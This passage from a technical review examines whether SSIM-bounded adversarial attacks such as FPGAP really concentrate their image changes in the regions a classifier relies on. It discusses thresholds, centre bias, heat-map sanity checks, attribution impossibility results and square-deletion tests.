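Recall gives a second estimate of the ratio to chance. For a single picture, recall divided by the share of pixels marked equals precision divided by the base rate. Over many pictures the two can differ, because the recall calculation gives more weight to pictures in which the attack marked many pixels. The recall estimate is 1.8 for FPGAP, 0.86 for L2 PGD and 0.78 for L-infinity PGD. FPGAP's overlap was probably somewhat weaker in the pictures where it marked the most pixels.

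FPGAP's marks fell in the highlighted region about twice as often as random marks would have, while the two PGD attacks' marks fell there no more often than random ones. Chance therefore does not explain the published result, so any case against it has to rest on how the attacks were compared.

### Attacks of different sizes

Pochimireddy and colleagues chose each attack's settings so that its fooling rate was close to 1. This seems fair, since it prevents an attack from looking well aimed merely because it is too weak to work, but it also forces the less efficient attacks to make very large changes. FGSM needed a limit of 0.5, which is 64 or 128 grey levels depending on which of the two common pixel scales the experiment used. An attack that changes every pixel by that much will damage local structure almost everywhere.

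L2 PGD is the more important comparison, and its perturbation also seems to have been much larger than necessary. If a share $m$ of the pixels in the SSIM map each lose more than 0.11, the image's average SSIM falls by more than $0.11m$. L2 PGD marked 30% of the pixels, so its average SSIM was at most 0.967. FPGAP marked 4.5%, so its average was at most 0.995.

A separate comparison in the same paper set all the attacks to an average SSIM of about 0.998, and L2 PGD still fooled the classifier on 97.6% of ImageNet pictures. At that average, no more than $0.002/0.11$ of the pixels, or 1.8%, can fall below the threshold. So if both comparisons computed SSIM the same way, L2 PGD can fool the classifier on almost every picture while marking fewer pixels than FPGAP did in the location test. Nobody has published L2 PGD's precision at that setting.

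### Stopping at the first success

The last few per cent of pictures were so difficult for L2 PGD probably because it used one limit for the whole dataset. FPGAP's limit varies by picture, and it stops as soon as the label changes, so it can continue for longer on a difficult picture.

Suppose one photograph needs a change of size 1 to fool the classifier and another needs a change of size 5. FPGAP makes changes of about 1 and 5, an average of 3. An attack with a single limit of 3 changes the first photograph three times as much as necessary and fails on the second. With a limit of 5, the attack can succeed on both, but if it uses the whole limit, it changes the first photograph five times as much as necessary.

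Adjusting the perturbation size to each picture may also account for much of FPGAP's higher fooling rate at equal picture quality. When every attack was set to an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 65 decibels, FPGAP fooled the classifier on nearly all ImageNet pictures, while L2 PGD fooled it on 74%. This ratio is based on squared pixel error and doesn't involve SSIM. An attack that adjusts its size to each picture should do better at the same average ratio, whatever kind of limit it uses.

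An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to an equal comparison. For a few pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pochimireddy and colleagues fixed the number of iterations and searched for the smallest limit at which each attack succeeded. They then plotted the absolute pixel differences, which do not depend on SSIM. In these plots, the L2 PGD changes tended to concentrate around the digit after more iterations, though Pochimireddy and colleagues judged the SSIM-limited attacks to be well localised at every setting. The gap between the attacks evidently narrows when each uses no more change than it needs. These are example pictures without a location score, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain on ImageNet.

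### One threshold for every attack

The size of a perturbation affects precision because the threshold is the same for every attack. Suppose an attack lowers local SSIM by 0.12 in the highlighted region and by 0.04 everywhere else. With a threshold of 0.11, only the highlighted region counts as perturbed, and precision is 100%. Doubling the change at every pixel leaves the changes in the same places but increases the drops to roughly 0.35 and 0.14. Every pixel then counts as perturbed, and precision falls to the base rate of 16%.

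Pochimireddy and colleagues plotted their scores for many thresholds, and FPGAP stayed ahead, so its lead did not come from the choice of 0.11. But at any shared threshold, the larger attack tends to mark more pixels. Comparing the attacks at equal area would require a different threshold for each one.

The published averages don't determine the result of such a comparison. L2 PGD's marked pixels inside the region made up about 5% of the picture, slightly more than the 4.5% that FPGAP marked in total. The 4.5% of pixels that L2 PGD changed most, as measured by SSIM, could therefore all have been inside the region or all outside it.

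Researchers have already met this threshold problem in weakly supervised object localisation, which means finding objects with networks trained only on image labels. Several methods seemed to improve on the class activation map. On a dataset of bird photographs, for instance, the share of pictures with both the right label and a well-placed box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) retested five of these methods in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, using the same tuning data and the best threshold for each. The best method beat the plain class activation map by an average of 0.2 percentage points over three datasets. Some of the newer methods spread their heat maps more widely over the object, which produced better boxes at a fixed threshold without making the map more accurate.

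For pictures with traced objects, Choe and colleagues replaced the single threshold with average precision. This is the area under the precision-recall curve obtained by ranking the pixels from highest to lowest value and applying every possible cut-off. A random map scores about the fraction of pixels that belong to the object. Only the order of the pixels matters, so doubling an attack's strength would not change its score if the order stayed the same. Using average precision for perturbations would remove the problem in the example above.

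Their score for hand-drawn boxes is less suitable. It uses the best threshold for each method, draws a box around the largest connected highlighted area, and counts a success if the box reaches an IoU of 50%. The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), points out that this score assumes the object is usually large and tests only one level of accuracy. A perturbation often consists of scattered specks, so its largest connected area may not represent its location well. The 50% cutoff also hides a lot of variation. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), a success rate of 98.45% on the bird photographs corresponds to an IoU of only 73.12%, and a box with an IoU of 49.9% fails just as one with 1% does.

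Size and threshold cannot be the whole explanation. FGSM marked so many pixels that its precision had to be close to the base rate, but L2 PGD left 70% of the pixels unmarked. If L2 PGD's largest drops in SSIM had followed the heat map even loosely, its precision should have been noticeably above 16%. Either L2 PGD made its changes elsewhere, or the SSIM map misrepresents where they were.

### Using SSIM to find the changes

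In this experiment SSIM both limits FPGAP's changes and determines which pixels count as changed for every attack. This is a problem because the map responds more to the same change where local contrast is low.

*Extended object reconstruction in adaptive-optics imaging* (2012) gives the SSIM map for a picture of Saturn with white noise spread evenly across it. The map shows worse quality on the smooth body of the planet than along the edges.

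An L-infinity attack is close to evenly spread noise, so local contrast strongly affects its overlap score. In the earlier example, changing every pixel by 6 grey levels lowered $S_2$ by 0.35 in a nearly flat patch of sky and by 0.04 in a high-contrast patch of the boat. With a threshold of 0.11, only the sky counts as perturbed. A 6-level change unrelated to the underlying pattern lowers $S_2$ by more than 0.11 only where the local standard deviation is below about 11 grey levels. This size of change is realistic, since the limit for L-infinity PGD was between 4 and 8 levels, depending on the pixel scale.

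If the highlighted regions usually have more texture than their surroundings, an evenly spread attack will score below the base rate. This could explain why the precision of L-infinity PGD was 0.8 times the base rate, even if the attack did not avoid the regions the classifier uses.

A similar problem may have affected L2 PGD. Any noise left over from PGD's random starting point would lower SSIM most in smooth areas. FPGAP has no such noise because it starts from the original image. The gradient is also not zero in the background, so a large L2 attack makes some change there. In a smooth background, even a small change can cross the threshold.

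The same bias makes FPGAP's published result more impressive, because the attack's precision was more than twice the base rate even though the SSIM map tends to understate changes on textured objects. The scoring therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the attacks by lowering the scores of the norm-bounded ones. The bias would be reversed for a smooth object, such as Saturn, against a detailed background.

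Raw gradients suggest how far the SSIM map might be from the underlying changes. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 heat-map methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with traced objects, which covered 18% of the picture on average. For ResNet-50, 44% of the plain gradient map's total value fell inside the object, about 2.4 times the share expected if the value were spread evenly. Across seven other networks, the share inside the object ranged from 28% to 46%.

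A one-step L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to a closely related gradient, so its raw changes should be similarly concentrated. The ratio of 2.4 is close to FPGAP's 2.2 and was obtained without an SSIM limit. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different networks and differ in how the region was defined (traced objects or a heat map) and in what was measured (summed values or pixel counts). Still, they make it doubtful that L2 PGD's changes were placed no better than chance.

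The choice of SSIM program also matters. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* compares widely used versions and finds that they differ in the window and in whether they shrink the picture first. One uses a flat window of 8 by 8 pixels and moves it 4 pixels at a time, while several others use a weighted window of 11 by 11. A larger window spreads each change over more of the map and mixes smooth areas with nearby edges. Researchers have checked average SSIM against human ratings of whole pictures, but *Understanding SSIM* found no study that had checked the map this way.

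### Centre bias and object size

A perturbation can also overlap with a heat map because both are near the middle of the picture, where the subject usually is.

Choe and colleagues tested a heat map that was the same for every picture, a single bright blob in the centre. It located the object in 52.5% of ImageNet photographs, only 11 percentage points below the 63.5% average for class activation maps from three networks. On the bird photographs, the blob did better than two-thirds of the randomly chosen training settings for the methods they tested.

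Boxes make the problem worse because they are much larger than the objects. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the traced objects covered 18% of the picture but the boxes around them covered 59%, so a randomly chosen point would fall inside the box more often than not. Eight of the eleven methods that could run on ResNet-50 put the hottest point of their map inside the box at least 92% of the time. When the test instead measured how much of the map was inside the traced outline, no method on any network exceeded 60%. An attack scored against boxes, as SAIF was, therefore needs an especially high score to show that it targets the object.

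The base rate accounts for the region's size but not its position. To account for both, one could also measure how much the attack's changes overlap with a square of the same area in the centre of each picture. If the region covers 16% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the square would be about 90 pixels wide. If the changes overlapped with the square as much as with the heat map, the attack might only be concentrating changes in the middle of the picture. The 2.2 for FPGAP may partly reflect this centre bias. An evenly spread attack like FGSM would not benefit from it, so centre bias could widen the gap between the two attacks.

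Research on where people look offers a stricter control. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compares ways of scoring maps that predict where people will look, using data from 39 people viewing 300 pictures. One common score, the area under the ROC curve, is roughly the chance that a map gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a place where nobody did. Guessing gives 0.5.

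| Map used as the prediction | Ordinary score | Shuffled score |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Where people looked in another picture | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Where one other person looked in this picture | 0.80 | 0.64 |

On the ordinary score, a map of the picture's centre predicts gaze almost as well as a real viewer's eye movements do, and a map made from an unrelated picture scores well above chance. The shuffled score takes its comparison points from places where people looked in other pictures, which are also mostly near the centre. On this score, both maps drop to chance, while the real viewer's eye movements stay above it.

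A researcher could apply the same idea to perturbations by scoring each one against the heat map of its own picture and then against heat maps from other pictures. If FPGAP's precision of 0.36 fell to 0.25 with the other pictures' maps, nearly half of its advantage over the base rate of 0.16 would come from where objects usually are, and the rest from the particular picture. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that shuffled scoring penalises predictions near the centre even when they are right, so this control would probably underestimate how well an attack finds objects that are in the middle.

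Object size can also distort the averages. An attack that does twice as well as chance has a precision of 80% when the region covers 40% of the picture, but 4% when it covers 2%. The average of these two precisions depends mostly on the picture with the larger region. Comparing each picture's precision with its own base rate before averaging would give both pictures the same weight.

### A fairer comparison

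A better test would first make the attacks differ only in their constraint. FPGAP and L2 PGD should use the same loss, start from the original picture and stop at the first success. For each picture, the researcher could then give L2 PGD exactly the Euclidean length that FPGAP used. Some attacks will fail on some pictures at that length, so the location scores should cover only the pictures on which all of them succeed. Those pictures will be easier to attack than average, so it would help to repeat the test with each attack using the smallest perturbation that works.

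The comparison should also mark the same number of pixels for each attack. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does the equivalent for heat maps of electrical signals, marking the highest values until it has marked exactly as many points as the true disturbance contains. The score then depends on location rather than a threshold, and precision equals recall. The paper notes that a disturbance filling nearly the whole signal still gives a high score wherever the marks fall, so the base rate is still needed. For perturbations, marking the most changed 1%, 5% and 16% of the pixels would cover both sparse and widespread attacks, and average precision would summarise the whole range of areas.

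The researcher should rank the pixels twice, once by raw difference and once by the drop in SSIM. The resulting maps differ in smoothness, which can affect a score by itself. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports an example in a test of how often a heat map's highest point falls on the object. A method that assigns one value to each block of similar pixels had the best success rate, 96.1%, because the test counted a success if any pixel in the top block touched the object. When the test drew one pixel at random from that block, the method fell behind another that had scored 85.5%. Averaging the raw differences over the window that SSIM uses would make the two perturbation maps more comparable.

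Each score then needs two controls, the centre box of equal area and the heat maps from other pictures. If FPGAP still overlapped more than L2 PGD on raw differences, the SSIM limit would be moving the changes in a way its formula does not predict. If the two attacks overlapped equally on raw differences but L2 PGD overlapped less on the SSIM map, the scoring would account for that part of the gap. If neither attack's changes overlapped more with the heat map of the attacked picture than with those of other pictures, the overlap would mostly reflect where photographers place their subjects.

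## Whether heat maps mark the regions a classifier uses

All the overlap scores rely on the reference region being correct. In the ImageNet experiment, this region was the hottest part of a Grad-CAM++ map of the attacked network, MobileNetV2. If the map marks the wrong pixels, an attack could score well without changing any pixels the classifier uses.

A trustworthy reference region should change when the network learns something different, and it should leave out parts of the image that cannot affect the output. It should also be calculated independently enough of the attack that the two would not match just because their calculations are similar.

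### What the attack and the heat map share

The attack and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients of the same network, so some agreement is likely even if neither finds the region the classifier depends on. The chain rule gives the part they have in common. If $A^k_c$ is the value of late feature map $k$ at cell $c$, the gradient of the class score $Y$ at pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k,c} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_c} \cdot \frac{\partial A^k_c}{\partial x_i} .$$

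Grad-CAM++ turns the late-layer gradient into weights and multiplies them by the activations $A^k_c$. The input gradient at a pixel multiplies the same gradient by how strongly each activation responds to changes in that pixel.

In MobileNetV2 and many other modern networks, the shared factor contains no information about location. These networks average each late feature map to a single number before computing the scores, so $Y$ responds equally to every cell of a given map. The late-layer gradient therefore determines only which feature maps count. The locations in the heat map come from where those maps are active, and those in the input gradient come from the layers below.

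The locations can still agree for a mechanical reason. Most convolutional networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative. A cell at zero adds no heat, and it also passes no gradient back to the pixels. Suppose a feature map with a weight of 1 has three cells:

| Cell | Activation | Response to its pixels | Heat | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
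| Rigging | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both calculations leave out the sky, but the heat map is hottest on the hull, while an L2 attack changes the rigging five times as much as the hull. The attack also follows the gradient of the loss, which rises when any wrong class gains score. It may therefore change places where it can create evidence for another label, even if a heat map for the original label doesn't mark them.

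Shared gradients cannot explain all of the agreement, since the gradient-free RISE maps ranked the attacks in the same order. But every heat map and every attack also depends on the network's early layers. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that if the early layers do not respond to part of a picture, the later layers cannot respond to it either. They randomised the later layers of a VGG-16 network and computed heat maps with a method that passes relevance back layer by layer. The maps still showed a hat and the outline of a fish as relevant, and a lake surface and a lawn as irrelevant.

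An attack and a heat map might therefore both avoid a smooth lake even if the later layers had learned nothing. One could measure this effect by scoring FPGAP's changes against Grad-CAM++ maps from a copy of MobileNetV2 with randomised later layers. If the precision stayed near 0.36, most of the overlap would come from where the early layers respond.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced randomisation as a test of heat maps. They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network with random numbers, working from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until these had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks. If a map hardly changes in either test, it cannot explain what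 the network learned.

Plain input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the pixels, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test depends partly on how one compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between measures for a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. After full randomisation, the network's built-in heat map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means the same pattern. But the hottest 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close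 to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure here because heat maps have no negative values, so even two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

Binder and colleagues dispute the use of the test to rank methods. Two maps of pure noise have no covariance, so the contrast-and-pattern term of SSIM falls to

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2} .$$

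With a variance of 400 in each map and the usual constant, this score is about 0.07, so a method that explains nothing can do very well. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect. When Binder and colleagues covered the highlighted areas with blurred patches and recorded how the output changed, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, whereas the plain gradient had done better in the randomisation test.

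The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially designed pictures, and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods that use unmodified gradients respond to randomisation, but noted that the result depends on how one randomises the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) holds that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a map to count as an explanation, which fits all this evidence.

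Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++, and it may not pass their test even though Grad-CAM did. If MobileNetV2's final layer were replaced with a random one, Grad-CAM would add and subtract feature maps at random, which should change its heat map considerably. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive weights, so it would add up a random half of more than a thousand maps. The sum would probably look much like the network's overall activity, whichever half it used. The reference region in the ImageNet experiment may therefore depend less on the predicted class than a Grad-CAM region would.

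### Highlighting what the network cannot see

A stricter test uses a network that provably ignores part of the picture. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built one by modifying VGG-16. They permanently set to zero all connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to the rest of the network, so the lowest 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 71.5% for an unmasked version.

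They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. They scored each heat map from 0 to 100 by dividing the Euclidean length of its values in the invisible part by the Euclidean length of all its values. An even map would score about 49.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
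| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM can highlight regions the classifier doesn't use because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a map has the value 2 in two cells, and the class score has a gradient of 1 in the upper cell and 0 in the lower one. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies both values by that average, so each cell gets a heat of 1. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient, so the upper cell gets 2 and the lower one gets 0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in a simple masked network with random weights and more than 20 feature maps, the expected Grad-CAM heat is positive wherever the picture contains any activity.

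These pictures are a hard case because they deliberately put an animal where it cannot affect the network's output. The score also includes weak heat, and a threshold of 0.75 like the one in the ImageNet experiment might remove much of it. In MobileNetV2, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging it loses no information and Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM.

Grad-CAM++ has a different weakness in MobileNetV2, because it ignores feature maps that lower the class score. If one map contributes +3 to the score at a cell and another contributes −4, the cell lowers the score by 1. Grad-CAM gives the cell no heat, but Grad-CAM++ counts only the +3 and gives it a heat of 3.

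The masked network also shows that HiResCAM can leave blank pixels that affect the output. The disconnected rows made up 64% of the feature maps' height, but only 24% of the picture could not affect the output, because each cell in a late layer receives information from a wide area of pixels. HiResCAM left 61% of the picture blank, including a large area that affected the output through cells higher up. Any map made from late layers can therefore mark evidence some distance from the pixels that supplied it. An attack changes pixels directly, so part of its apparent mismatch with a heat map may come from this displacement.

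### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines attribution methods that satisfy two popular conditions, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, for a model that sums a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature's function would get on its own. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy both conditions.

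A model with one input, whose baseline is 0 and whose actual value is 1, shows the problem. The functions $x$ and $4x - 3x^2$ both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input an attribution of 1 in each case. But a small increase in the input raises the first function and lowers the second. An attacker needs to know how the output changes near the image, while the attribution depends on the whole path from the baseline.

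Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, these attributions alone cannot guarantee better results than guessing about how the output responds to a local change. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM++ because its rescaled values do not add up to a difference in output, so whether Grad-CAM++ has the same limitation remains open.

The same paper proves that the plain gradient gives the correct answer for sufficiently small changes. This makes it awkward to choose a map for testing an attack, because the map with the strongest guarantee is almost the same calculation as the attack's first step.

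In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, all five methods tested, including the plain gradient, were close to random guessing at predicting the effect of changing one pixel by up to a tenth of its range. However, a heat map could fail at this task and still mark the right part of the image. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by altering the input and observing the output. This can take a lot of computation. One of their guarantees requires about 20,000 model evaluations to check whether ten pixels matter.

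Neighbouring pixels cause a further difficulty because their values are usually correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, two equally accurate networks might rely on different pixels from a nearly identical pair, so a faithful ranking for one network would differ from a faithful ranking for the other. The paper's examples use tabular data, but the argument suggests that a precise pixel map describes one trained network and is a doubtful reference for attacks on another. Coarse maps are less affected because they group neighbouring pixels.

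### Vision transformers

Most evidence about attacks and heat maps comes from convolutional networks. Grad-CAM needs a spatial feature map near the output, but a vision transformer has a list of vectors, one per patch. Researchers usually arrange these vectors in a grid, but attention may already have mixed information from distant patches into each vector.

*HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a new heat-map method, compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier one was reliable on every family of vision transformers. It also found that faithfulness correlation, a common measure of whether heat matches the effect of removing pixels, was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. A score on that measure, good or poor, is therefore of little use in judging a map.

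The maps contain some information about which regions matter. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) blacked out the 196 patches of each picture one after another until all were black, and averaged the class score over the whole process. With the paper's own method, the average was 0.165 when the hottest patches went first and 0.548 when the coldest went first. For attention rollout, an older method that combines the network's attention weights, the figures were 0.205 and 0.474. Both methods ranked influential patches above unimportant ones, although a picture full of black squares is unlike anything the network saw in training.

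Grad-CAM did poorly on transformers in one comparison with human outlines. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained or fine-tuned 11 networks to classify pictures of pets. For each heat map, they selected the hottest pixels, taking as many as the animal's outline contained, and measured the share that fell inside the outline. The animals covered 29.7% of the picture on average, so random pixels would score about 0.30. Grad-CAM scored 0.46 on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but only 0.31 and 0.32 on the two transformers, even though they classified the pets almost perfectly. If someone repeated the SSIM experiment on a transformer and found no overlap with Grad-CAM, an inaccurate heat map would be as likely an explanation as the attack.

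### Attacks that change the map and keep the label

Small perturbations can shift a heat map even when the label stays the same. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's predictions and heat maps. If a network labels a picture "dog" with "cat" as its second choice, the attack finds another picture that the network confidently labels "cat". It then takes the most important pixels according to that picture's heat map and blends them into the dog picture with a weight of 3% to 15%.

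Pesce and colleagues tested this on ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Their attack changed the heat maps considerably more than random noise of the same strength did, particularly on the transformer. They measured similarity to the original pictures with SSIM, and the attacked pictures scored slightly lower than the noisy ones. A high SSIM between two pictures therefore doesn't guarantee that their heat maps agree.

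The attack targeted plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, so the result may not apply to Grad-CAM++. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work that used a different method, fine-tuning the network, to make Grad-CAM's maps unreliable.

The safest way to measure overlap is to compute the reference region on the original picture. A map of the perturbed picture could highlight the perturbation itself, especially if it explains the new label. If an attack adds faint evidence for "unicycle" to a picture of an ostrich, a map for "unicycle" ought to highlight that evidence, so the overlap would be high wherever the attack had put it. Even a map of the original picture may be sensitive to small changes in the picture, so it would help to recompute it under slight random noise and keep only the pixels that stay highlighted.

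### Boxes drawn by people

Boxes drawn by people avoid the circularity because they don't depend on gradients or a network. *SAIF* uses these boxes instead of class activation maps and reports the intersection over union (IoU) between the box and the changed pixels for attacks on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Localisation score |
|---|---|
| SAIF, any wrong label | 0.126 |
| SAIF, chosen wrong label | 0.118 |
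| SparseFool | 0.006 |
| TSAA | 0.006 |
| GreedyFool | 0.001 |

SAIF scores slightly lower when the attack aims for a chosen label, which the paper attributes to the need to add evidence for that label. The changes also usually moved from the face to the body when the new label was an inanimate object instead of another animal. The original label's evidence was the same in both cases, so a single reference region cannot be right for both attacks.

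SAIF's twentyfold lead is probably less impressive than it looks, because an attack that changes few pixels cannot reach a high IoU with a large box. In a 299-by-299-pixel image with a box covering 59% of it, 300 changed pixels would have an IoU of only about 0.006 even if all were inside the box. The three lower-scoring attacks may have changed fewer pixels.

SAIF's score of 0.126 is also hard to explain. The paper gives the limit on changes as 2,000 in one place and 200 in another. Even 2,000 well-placed changes would score at most 0.04 with the same box, and they could reach 0.126 only if the box covered no more than 18% of the picture. Small boxes in some photographs could have raised the average. SAIF may also have changed more pixels than the nominal limit, because it restricts the sum of the values in its mask, and many pixels can each have a small value. Without the number of changed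 pixels or the precision, the scores do not establish that SAIF targets objects better than the other attacks do.

### Classifiers that use the background

A more basic objection to boxes is that classifiers also use what lies outside them. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated the objects in ImageNet photographs from their backgrounds. Classifiers shown only the background did much better than chance. With the most damaging background chosen for each object, classifiers mislabelled up to 87.5% of the pictures even though they recognised the object correctly on its own. More accurate classifiers tended to depend less on backgrounds, so the problem may be smaller in current networks.

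Cedro and Chlebus trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays on which experts had outlined the affected area. The better networks ranked a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one about 87% of the time. Yet only 1% to 3% of the hottest pixels in the heat maps were inside the outline, which covered 1.4% of the image on average. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues elsewhere in the image.

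The small outlines could also explain the low scores. The average outline contained 709 pixels, fewer than the 1,024 in a single cell of a typical Grad-CAM map, so Grad-CAM could hardly have traced it. But the plain gradient, which gives a value for every pixel, scored only slightly better. The overlap score cannot show whether the networks used other parts of the image or both kinds of map failed to mark the parts the networks used.

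An attack on such a network might therefore score badly against the expert's outline because it changed the regions the network actually uses. The same could happen with a box around a boat if the classifier relied on the water. A tighter outline would locate the object more exactly but wouldn't solve this problem.

### Choosing a reference region

The choice of reference determines which claim an overlap can support.

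| Reference region | What high overlap supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ map | The changes fall where late layers respond to features that favour the class | Whether the output depends on those pixels |
| Hand-drawn box or outline | The changes fall on the object | Whether the classifier uses the object |
| Area whose removal lowers the class score | The changes fall where the classifier needs the original content | Whether small changes there have much effect |
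| Evidence planted by the researcher | The attack follows evidence known to decide the label | Whether it does so in ordinary photographs |

Tests that plant the evidence for a label in the image come closest to having a known answer to check heat maps against. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heat maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and they looked different from those of a random network. The maps therefore marked what the network used, at least in this simple setting.

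The same pictures could test the SSIM attack without a heat map. A researcher would attack both networks and compare where the changes fell. If the changes moved from the digit to the shape when only the network's task changed, their location would depend on the evidence each network used. If they stayed on whichever object had more contrast, the picture itself would determine much of their location. Giving the digit and the shape equal size and contrast, and randomly swapping their positions, would remove most other reasons for the changes to fall on one rather than the other.

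## Whether changes in those regions are what fool the classifier

Even with a reliable reference region, an overlap score cannot show which of an attack's changes switched the label. Finding out requires deleting part of the perturbation, moving it, or keeping the attack out of part of the image. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly with attacks that had no SSIM limit.

### Deleting one square at a time

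*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* describes a test that undoes a successful attack piece by piece. It divides the picture into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, restores one square to its original pixels, leaves the rest of the perturbation in place and records how the network's scores change. Each attack has a true label to suppress and a target label to promote. If $Z_0$ and $Z_t$ are the scores of those labels and $\delta_p$ is the change in square $p$, restoring the square has two effects:

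$$d_0 = Z_0(x' - \delta_p) - Z_0(x') \quad \text{and} \quad d_t = Z_t(x') - Z_t(x' - \delta_p).$$

Here $d_0$ is how far the true label's score recovers, and $d_t$ is how far the target label's score falls. A small positive number replaces any negative value. The square's sensitivity is $d_0 + d_t$, and its promotion-suppression ratio is $r = \log_2(d_t / d_0)$.

Suppose an attack has made a network label a badger as a computer. Restoring one square raises the badger score by 0.5 and lowers the computer score by 2. The sensitivity is $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$, and the ratio is $\log_2(2/0.5) = 2$. A ratio above 1 means that the square's change mainly promoted the new label, and a ratio below −1 means that it mainly suppressed the old one. In the paper's own badger example, most squares mainly promoted "computer".

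Across 5,000 adversarial pictures, squares with larger changes tended to have larger effects. The correlation was strongest for the group-sparse attack and weakest for iterated FGSM, with the Carlini–Wagner and elastic net attacks in between. The attacks ranked in the same order by how much their perturbations overlapped with heat maps.

The straight-line approximation predicts much of this. In the earlier four-pixel example, the L2 attack changes pixel 1 the most, and undoing that change removes 32.4 points of the 40-point rise in loss. The L-infinity attack changes every pixel by the same amount, but undoing the change to pixel 1 still removes 18 points of the 32-point rise. So when an attack makes all its changes the same size, that size is a poor guide to how much each change affects the loss.

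The researchers got stronger evidence by rerunning the attacks on only the most sensitive squares. They excluded the least sensitive ones, which together accounted for up to 30% of the total sensitivity. On a ResNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack then changed about 21,000 values instead of 268,000 and still succeeded on every picture, while the perturbation's L2 length rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. Iterated FGSM changed 61,000 values instead of 266,000 and succeeded on 96.7% of pictures. So an attack can spread over a whole picture even when changing a small part of it would be enough.

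However, the researchers chose those squares by their effect on the scores, without using a heat map. When they confined the attack to the region that a class activation map highlighted for the true label, it needed much larger changes. For a picture of a flatworm that the attack caused to be classified as a "knot", the largest change to any one square rose from 0.25 to 1.2 in L2 length. They explain that much of the original perturbation had been raising the score for "knot", and the best place to do that was outside the flatworm region.

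Some of FPGAP's useful changes may likewise fall outside the highlighted region, even though it has no target label. The deletion test would be easy to run on FPGAP. One would restore either the region that Grad-CAM++ highlights or other parts of the picture containing an equal share of the squared change, and compare how often the original label returned. The shares must be equal because otherwise the region with more change would have an advantage.

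### Changes that depend on each other

Deleting the perturbation from one square at a time can mislead when the effect of one square depends on another. If the changes in either of two squares are enough to switch the label, deleting one has little effect, so neither seems to matter. If the attack needs both, deleting either one makes it fail, and the separate effects add up to more than the effect of deleting both.

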